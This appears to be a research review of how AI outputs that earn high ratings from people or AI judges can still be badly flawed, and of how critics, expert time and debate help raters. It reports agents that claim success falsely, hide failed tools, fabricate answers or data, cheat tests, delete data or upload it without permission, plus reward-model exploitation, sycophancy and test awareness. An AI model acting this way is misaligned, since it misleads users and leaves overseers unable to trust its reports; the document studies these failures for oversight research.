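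| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Judge solves the task first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the faulty programs joined the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, although the two don't touch. The judge praised the line of code that caused this error, saying it did what the task required. The defence failed on the second task because the judge's own solution was wrong, so programs with the same mistake got high scores. On two easier tasks, the programs were correct from the start, so there was nothing to exploit.

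Only 4 of 96 programs on the interval task fooled a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It solved that task in all three attempts, while the larger judge solved it in one of three. Gozel concludes that a judge's reliability depends on whether it can do the particular task, not on how capable it is in general. The programs were also less flawed than an empty answer, since they passed all the visible tests and about two-thirds of the hidden ones. They could still cause real trouble, for example by silently merging separate bookings.

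### A model that learned about its grader's errors

All these models learned their judges' weaknesses by trial and error. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), built a model at Anthropic and taught it about such weaknesses beforehand. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model on generated articles, research papers and company memos that described these errors as fact.

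The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with a simulated reward model that had those errors. They removed any example answers that the other five errors could have influenced, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting those five. After this training, the model exploited those five much more often than before. It also exploited new errors described in its instructions. For example, when given a news article claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, it put a needless code block into an answer about solar panels.

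So the model had learned to do whatever it had read that reward models favour, which is more general than learning 47 habits. Sheshadri and colleagues got a similar result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It exploited the held-out errors after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after only imitating the better ones.

Marks and colleagues set up most of the conditions themselves. The training documents stated the errors outright, and the later training rewarded the model for exploiting nearly all of them, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. But the model did exploit errors it was never rewarded for exploiting. A model rewarded for exploiting a few of human raters' mistakes might likewise begin to exploit others it has read about.

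Most of the invented errors would do little damage, and a person would soon question the chocolate. Leaving out advice to see a doctor is more serious, and it is harder to notice because the answer contains nothing that looks wrong.

### Whether people fall for the same outputs

Zheng and colleagues write that people would never prefer their fixed text. They didn't test this, but it is hard to doubt, since the text doesn't address anyone's question. The same goes for a one-character answer. The refusals that GPT-4.1 favored would probably also do badly with people, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers marked refusals down more than any other fault.

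Two studies showed people outputs that had been optimised for an automatic score, and people mostly rejected the exploits. In the study of Reddit summaries, people's preferences turned against the most heavily optimised models. In the other study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of GPT-3.5 gave feedback and scores. The researchers hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds, and three of them scored each essay using the same criteria as the AI judge.

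The AI judge gave the edited essays much higher scores than people did. People's scores fell in the last round, while the judge's stayed high. People found the edited essays no better than earlier drafts, or slightly worse, so the essays weren't egregiously bad. People and the judge clearly agreed only that grammar and punctuation kept improving. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones, so the exploit didn't carry over even to the same model in a new conversation. With GPT-4 as editor and judge, the scores were still inflated, but people also thought the later essays had improved.

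People and reward models share some preferences, though these may be stronger in the reward model. In the Reddit study, people made small improvements to summaries, and the researchers checked how often others preferred the improved version.

| Summaries compared | People preferred the improved version | Reward model preferred the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 84.1% | 82.8% |
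| Improvements that made the summary shorter | 76.4% | 62.6% |

When an improvement shortened the summary, people were about 8 percentage points less likely to recognise it, and the reward model about 20. Part of each drop may be justified, because a shorter summary can lose useful detail. A model optimised against this reward model would at first gain approval from people as its summaries grew, but would then keep lengthening them beyond what people like. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies. Something similar seems likely there, since people may appreciate an apology after a mistake but not in every answer. A taste that people share with a reward model can therefore mildly inflate human ratings without earning high marks for a model's worst outputs.

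Subtle mistakes are more likely to carry over to people. In the mathematics experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the errors that remained with a better AI verifier were subtler, and people in a flawed pilot study also found them harder to catch. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth the size of the model they checked, but some still worked against verifiers a thousandth its size.

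Neither Zhou nor Gozel showed the outputs to people. Given a minute, a person would probably catch many of Zhou's wrong answers, because Kirchner and colleagues' raters correctly judged most of the misleading solutions to similar problems. Gozel's interval programs might fool people more often. Someone who thinks in whole numbers could easily agree that an interval ending at 2 "touches" one starting at 3, and would then approve the program for the same reason the AI judge did.

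The clearest case of an egregious exploit carrying over to people is still Liang and colleagues' shop assistant, which was trained on simulated customers and then earned fairly good marks from real ones. Neither group could see the products' features. Anyone can reject an empty answer, but even a skilled customer could not have known that a television lacked the resolution the assistant had promised.

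## Highly rated failures in deployed systems

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study eventually learned whether their television had the right resolution, but users of a real product may never find out whether an answer was right. Developers also seldom publish the ratings their models receive. The best-documented failure that people rated well is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

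### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a mixture of rewards, such as for answers that are correct, safe or liked by users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

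OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check before release | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

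In such user trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and how people use the model. The expert testers had doubts but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against good test results and satisfied users. It released the model because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

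The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

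On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Liang and colleagues' shop assistant had also learned from short-term feedback.

This is the clearest known case of bad behaviour passing a release check that relied on user ratings. The affirmations about hunger are egregious, because any doctor would condemn them. But OpenAI hasn't published the ratings from the trial, and a good average is little evidence about a model's worst answers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contained something as bad as the affirmations. Even if every user in those conversations pressed thumbs-down, overall approval would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a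 slightly warmer tone in the other 999 could easily make up for it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, 500,000 of those conversations would contain something that bad.

So the trial suggests that users liked the model overall, not that they rated its worst answers highly. Some users might have done so, since a person who asks for praise of hunger may be pleased to get it, like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

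The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and outsiders can't test them separately. The company says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This is plausible, because crowd workers in earlier experiments also mildly preferred agreement. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

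Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also concluded that it should have given more weight to its expert testers, who had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings, although they hadn't identified what it was.

A year later, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, and this reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it picked up the habit, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models. The habit came from an automatic score and did little harm, but it shows that behaviour rewarded for one personality can spread well beyond it.

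### Llama 4 and public votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into a public ranking, which developers often cite in their announcements.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for Maverick that came from an experimental version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and people couldn't download. The score put that version second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Its answers tended to be long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters.

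The difference in rank suggests that conversational style can win a lot of votes. It doesn't show that the experimental version's answers were worse than the released version's, because Meta didn't publish a comparison of their accuracy. Luck may also have raised the experimental version's rank. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch, and the top scorer among that many is likely to owe part of its score to chance. Some of these researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

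Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It gave examples where the winning answer was factually wrong. Surge benefits if developers distrust free public votes, and its figure covers every kind of disagreement, not only factual errors. The figure is also suspiciously high, because random choices between two answers would disagree with an expert about half the time. Either these votes carried almost no information or the 500 were not typical. The examples are better evidence than the percentage because they show that a false answer can win, though not how often it does.

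### Agents that describe their own work

A chatbot's user can read the whole answer, but an AI agent may spend hours editing files and running commands and then present a summary. Users who read only the summary have to guess what happened, as Lang and colleagues' raters do from a log file.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and left out or played down what was missing. Their reports contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with neat check marks. They tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where a failure would have been more obvious.

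In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running operations concurrently and to make those operations interruptible. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones, and nothing became interruptible. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Anyone who read the code carefully would have judged the work clearly bad, but the summary and test results looked fine.

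When Greenblatt asked directly whether the model had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. It described the errors as soon as Greenblatt asked about them. The models evidently had the information they needed for an honest report.

Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. These reviewers helped, but they sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact type of cheating to look for. Attempts that involved cheating tended to accomplish less but look better. A developer who ran several attempts and kept the one with the best review could therefore end up selecting for cheating.

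Greenblatt is one expert describing his own experience, which he says is not typical. His tasks were unusually hard and difficult to check, and the models often worked unsupervised. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary code. In some cases he also found it hard to tell whether a model had misled him or failed to understand the task. He guesses that, on tasks that are hard to grade, training rewarded work that looked complete, but he had no access to the training. He gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be much smaller within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result.

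An agent can also invent its results completely. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) presents 200 simple tasks in which part of the agent's environment is broken, such as a tool for downloading files. An honest agent would report the failed download, but a deceptive one makes up the file's contents, saves the file and tells the user that the download succeeded. The user then has a file with the right name and no obvious reason to doubt it.

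### Figures from the developers

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two figures from them to argue that AI agents already make misleading claims about their work. Both come from programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time when it had no special instructions. The other figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose system card also gives earlier models' results on the same task, from tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research.

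| Model | How often it falsely said it had completed the task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% |

The figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 measure different things, since a model can try to cheat a test and then admit it, or lie about the result without trying to cheat. Impossible tasks are a special case, because a model can only appear to succeed at them by cheating or lying. On Apollo's other tests for hidden or misleading behaviour, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive. Nobody asked users to rate these outputs, so the figures show that models make false claims of success but don't show whether people believe them.

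OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that these models went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* highlights the card's finding that, in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

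The next major model did better. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff and had both models continue each one in a simulation. An AI monitor then read the models' reasoning and flagged bad behaviour.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a minor flag, for instance for overclaiming success | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Tasks with a serious flag, for instance for deleting data without permission | 0.135% | 0.063% |

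In a separate test of tasks that encourage dishonesty, Sol gave misleading accounts of its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that didn't work, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that the tool had failed. Apollo found an even larger difference in a simulated research project, where Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000.

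Astra may have improved less than these numbers suggest. In the simulated coding tasks, it showed awareness in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Somewhat reassuringly, the serious flags still fell by a similar amount when OpenAI excluded the cases where either model had shown this awareness. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Since the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have missed more of Astra's faults than of Sol's. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, says the low rates it found aren't substantial evidence about whether Astra is well behaved.

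Rates from different system cards aren't comparable either. Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour was about 0.25% in its own card and 0.135% in the card for Astra. The definition was nearly the same in both, but the tasks and monitoring system were different.

### Cheating on automatic tests

Rogero's report, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many other cases in which models found unintended ways to get a high score. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, so it has a reason to emphasise such cases, but most of them come from AI companies and independent testers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. When the software company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on another programming test, an AI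 auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of them.

These models exploited automatic scores, and no person had to approve the result. A copied solution may also work well, so the output isn't necessarily bad. But the score misleads buyers, who will expect the model to solve new problems equally well.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, with exceptions for one company's models in each, and a third in which they cheated less. The trend toward more sophisticated methods of cheating is clearer. More elaborate exploits are usually harder for human raters to recognise, so this trend matters even if models cheat no more often than before.

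One finding in the report does involve human ratings. Anthropic trained models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, such as deceiving people. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It would explain this result if human ratings correct only the faults people can see, but the feedback may also have included too few complex tasks.

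### Real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents that software developers had shared publicly. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 of them after checking the evidence. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when it had not.

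In 90.5% of all episodes, the failures caused the developer only extra work and a loss of trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Those 11 included agents that published a software release without confirmation or deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. These figures are rough, because GPT-5.4's labels for the severity of damage matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

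Between early 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. Part of this growth may have occurred because command-line sessions became more common in the data. Misreporting accounts for 26.7% of the episodes with command-line agents and 20.4% of those with agents inside a code editor. Within each group, the upward trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

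Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed it was false and said so in the chat. The study is therefore good evidence that agents make false claims in ordinary use, but it leaves out false claims that developers believed and problems they fixed without comment.

The research organisation Transluce avoided this problem by examining complete records of sessions, whether or not the user had complained. For its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Claude Opus 5 compared agents' claims with records of their actions in 8,600 sessions. Some of the sessions came from a public collection that Tang and colleagues had also used, and in 1.8% of these Claude found severe overselling, meaning a false claim that was flagrant or had serious consequences. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, challenged each severe verdict to reduce false alarms.

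In one case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the user's decisions for other agents to follow, but a broken tool returned an empty answer to all 16 questions. The agent made up an answer each time, wrote the results into the project's files and presented them to the user as "Decisions Captured". The user was puzzled, because nobody had asked them anything. Someone else on the project who read only the files would have seen a clear, detailed list of decisions and would probably have thought it was good work.

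The true rate of severe overselling may be higher than 1.8%. Transluce found it difficult to detect omissions, such as a required review that an agent never started, because the judge had to check the entire record for something that wasn't there. Transluce didn't try to measure laziness, for similar reasons. The judge also didn't have access to the full code, so it sometimes couldn't determine how much a skipped test mattered. Greenblatt also found that a persuasive write-up can fool an AI reviewer as well as a person.

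### Failures that nobody notices

Most public evidence starts with a complaint, so a drop in complaints is hard to interpret. The decline that Tang and colleagues found could mean that agents had improved or that developers had started to read less of the agents' work. Developers objected less than half as often per message to command-line agents as to agents inside a code editor, although they often give command-line agents larger tasks. More can go wrong in a larger task, but the developer may see less of it.

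But publicity can also make terrible answers seem more common than they are. Journalists and users pass on the most shocking answers they can find, and some of them set out to provoke such answers, like the person who pretended to have an eating disorder. These answers prove that a model can produce something terrible, but they don't show how often it does so for people who aren't testing it.

The problem with the GPT-4o update came to light quickly because anyone can recognise extravagant flattery. If an update had instead made ChatGPT more likely to overlook a clause deep in a long lease, while keeping its answers clear and friendly, it could have passed the same user trial. Tenants who got the wrong advice would have had no reason to complain until they tried to move out.

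## How much time, expertise and AI help protect raters

A rater who misses a clause deep in a lease might find it with another hour, a law degree or an AI assistant that points to the right page. The way a developer organises the rating therefore partly determines how bad a highly rated output can be. Any of these kinds of help can change how often raters miss faults and how often they object to work that is fine. Researchers have mostly measured these changes on ordinary errors. But if a developer trains a model on ratings from people who have help, the remaining faults will tend to be ones the help doesn't reveal. The most informative tests therefore use outputs optimised to get past raters who have that help.

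### More time and expertise

Expertise helps raters when it matches the task. In Wu and Aji's study, graduates rated answers with major errors well below short correct ones, while crowd workers barely noticed the errors. But the teaching experts who watched the biology lesson all accepted its mistake about meiosis.

Extra time seems to help raters less when they lack the relevant knowledge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which answer was right, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time (the actual figure was 75%).

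Participants' research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer, but that gain could have come from simply growing more confident in GPT-4's answers, which were usually right. Their confidence did rise, even in the wrong answers, though by less. They ended up right about 74% of the time, no more often than if they had accepted every answer. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A layperson can easily miss a contradiction in a difficult field, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

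Experienced people with plenty of time also miss faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training to review programs with planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a program, and could run it and consult manuals. AI reviewers still caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some software libraries well and some bugs were difficult.

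Neither experiment included a group with less time, so they can't show how much each extra minute helps. They also don't show how well experts who take their time would judge the output of a model trained on such experts' ratings.

### AI-written critiques

Raters can also get help from a critic, a model that reads an output and lists possible faults. Checking a suspected fault is usually easier than finding one. A layperson who would never have reached clause 31 can read it once a critic points to it.

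In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave raters unlimited time to list every fault they could find in short summaries of longer texts. Some raters also saw eight critiques from a model. The people who wrote one set of summaries had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect, and they later judged whether the raters' criticisms were valid.

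| Result on deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid share of all criticisms | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Critiques helped raters find two-thirds more planted flaws, but they still missed more than half of the flaws. False alarms and valid criticisms both rose by about two-thirds. On ordinary summaries written by a model, the critiques lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, although raters also found more major and critical faults.

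The people who wrote the misleading summaries were trying to fool readers, not the critic. A model trained against both might do better. Critics also have a more basic weakness, which is that a model's critiques can leave out information it has about a flaw. Saunders and colleagues picked the better of two summaries using either the model's own verdict on whether each had a flaw or people's ratings of how serious its written critiques were. Using the verdicts led to better picks, and this advantage didn't shrink in larger models.

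McAleese and colleagues wanted planted bugs that were harder to catch, so contractors inserted a bug and then checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the program, and OpenAI trained a new critic, CriticGPT, on such rankings. Because the contractors knew where the real bug was, a made-up bug was unlikely to earn a critique a high ranking, even if it sounded more impressive.

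Contractors wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT's help than they did alone. They also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. These effects are linked because a longer list of criticisms is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues don't know what balance between finding real bugs and avoiding false ones would be best for training.

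OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted a false criticism. Still, it suggests that a second contractor's opinion adds less than a critique does.

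Testing a critic on bugs it sometimes misses is milder than testing it on outputs designed to defeat it, because a critic that misses a bug once in three attempts may catch it in the other two. Training a model to satisfy contractors who use CriticGPT would select much more strongly for faults that both the contractors and CriticGPT miss. McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive.

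Raters may also trust an assistant too much. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about fact-checking research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) describes how an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy but make them less accurate than they would be alone when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that raters relied too much on an AI fact-checker that displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having people involved.

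A hypothetical example shows why this matters under optimisation. Suppose raters judge 70% of claims correctly on their own. With an assistant, they judge 85% correctly when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the assistant is right about 90% of claims, their accuracy rises to 80.5%. But if training increases the share of claims that fool the assistant until it is right about only half, their accuracy falls to 62.5%. The raters would then do better without help, provided they could still judge 70% of these claims correctly on their own.

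### Debate between two models

Proponents of debate hope that each model will expose the other's false claims, which would make the truth easier to defend than a lie.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters had the story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant, a model assigned to defend an answer that was wrong half the time.

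| Help | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A judge who picks the wrong answer in a two-answer debate both misses a fault and raises a false alarm, so the human error rate of 12% covers both mistakes. Judges were also good at recognising which of their verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right.

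In this experiment, Khan and colleagues applied optimisation pressure by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model considered most persuasive. With stronger selection, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single consultant. Selection made consultants more convincing mainly when they defended the wrong answer, whereas in debates it gave the side with the right answer a bigger advantage. This is the most encouraging evidence that a form of help can keep working under optimisation. But the comparison across levels of selection used AI judges, and best-of-n selection applies less pressure than training.

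*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) goes further by training models to win. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 56.7% after hearing one consultant, and 62.0% after hearing a separate consultant for each answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added less.

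The quotation checker was probably important to Khan and colleagues' result. They point out that without it, a debater on the wrong side could have invented a different story, and the judges would have had no way to find out. It is also unclear whether the method would work with models more inclined to deceive.

Earlier experiments with human-written arguments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges saw one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, judges did about as well without any arguments.

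Access to the text may explain part of the difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the source, so part of that advantage probably comes from giving judges evidence rather than from better checking. In their own experiment, AI judges saw the whole programming task or logic puzzle and a stronger model's solution. In some cases, the judges also heard from a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution.

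In three of five combinations of models, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower when they heard from a critic as well as the solution's author. False alarms stayed about the same. In the other two, the critic had no effect because it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges in those two also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique helped as much as a full debate. But Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, and they didn't train a model on the verdicts to see which errors would remain.

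A newer experiment with human judges had weaker results than Khan and colleagues'. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of judges who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower, so part of its rise could be a return to the average. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

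### Help that adds little to raters' own knowledge

The consultant in Khan and colleagues' study was wrong half the time, so a judge gained nothing by accepting whatever it said. A real assistant is usually right, so judges can find it hard to be more accurate than they would be if they accepted all its answers.

Bowman and colleagues' participants beat the model on exam questions, getting 75% right while the model got at most 66%. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and that they did best on questions where they sent none. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

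Rough arithmetic shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Participants scored 57% without help, which on four-option questions corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 66% of the time, they will score about 80%. The real figure would be lower, since the model probably also does worse on questions that people find hard. The strategy doesn't require raters to find faults in what the model wrote, and it stops helping once the model knows everything they do. It doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, where participants had no prior knowledge.

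Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69%. Those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

In the other experiment, which allowed 20 minutes of online research, half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The list made no difference to how far participants moved towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but those with the list moved towards it slightly less when it was right. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39%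 of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

These forms of help were simple, so the results provide little evidence about longer debates. The errors were also ones GPT-4 ordinarily makes. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a method such as debate had outperformed judges who only heard from a strong model that chose its own answer.

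### Letting a debater overrule some human answers

UK AISI has outlined a protocol for debates whose outcome depends on a question that most people get wrong. It requires that humans err on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody needs to know which ones.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. They break the dispute into smaller questions for people to answer. Before they start, Bob fixes a rule that marks certain questions as unreliable, and he can replace the human answer to any of those questions with whatever answer he likes. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of questions, and the organisers check this limit on a random sample.

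Suppose Alice claims that a tenant may leave early, and most people wrongly agree that clause 14 proves her right. If Bob's rule covers questions of this kind, he can reverse their answer and win. Alice can win only if her case holds up no matter which small set of answers Bob overrules, for instance because several independent clauses support it. This also causes more false alarms, since Bob can defeat a true statement that depends on one rare kind of question.

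Bob's complete rule would be too long to write down, so the protocol uses a frozen copy of Bob to decide whether the rule applies to each question. The organisers reset the copy each time to keep its decisions consistent. But the copy would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance, and it is unclear whether a real model could do this. The protocol is designed to withstand a debater that searches for human errors, but so far it exists only in theory.

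It also requires small questions that people can answer correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that even after a research problem is divided up, experts will disagree about some parts, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a model is scheming. Dividing the problem can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

### Datasets of annotated flaws

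To test critics or debates, researchers need outputs whose flaws are already known. A rater who rejects a flawed answer may have found the flaw or objected to something harmless, and researchers can't tell which if they record only whether the verdict was right. A rater who is right for the wrong reason may fail on the next, harder question.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of solutions that experts checked, identifying the errors in them. The counts in the table include only examples that the experts considered reliable.

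| Subject | Solutions or arguments | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 222 | Models answered questions selected to be difficult for them |
| Advanced science | 382 | Experts wrote the flawed solutions |
| Mathematics | 190 | Models wrote correct and flawed solutions |
| Programming | 1,266 | Models argued for and against proposed programs |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | 372 | Models wrote solutions, which experts judged sentence by sentence |

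Some of the programming arguments are right that a program is faulty but wrong about why, so they test whether a judge checks the reason as well as the verdict. The errors in these datasets are generally serious enough to make the final answer wrong. The annotations describe or locate the errors but don't grade their severity, so a study of egregious outputs would need experts to add those grades.

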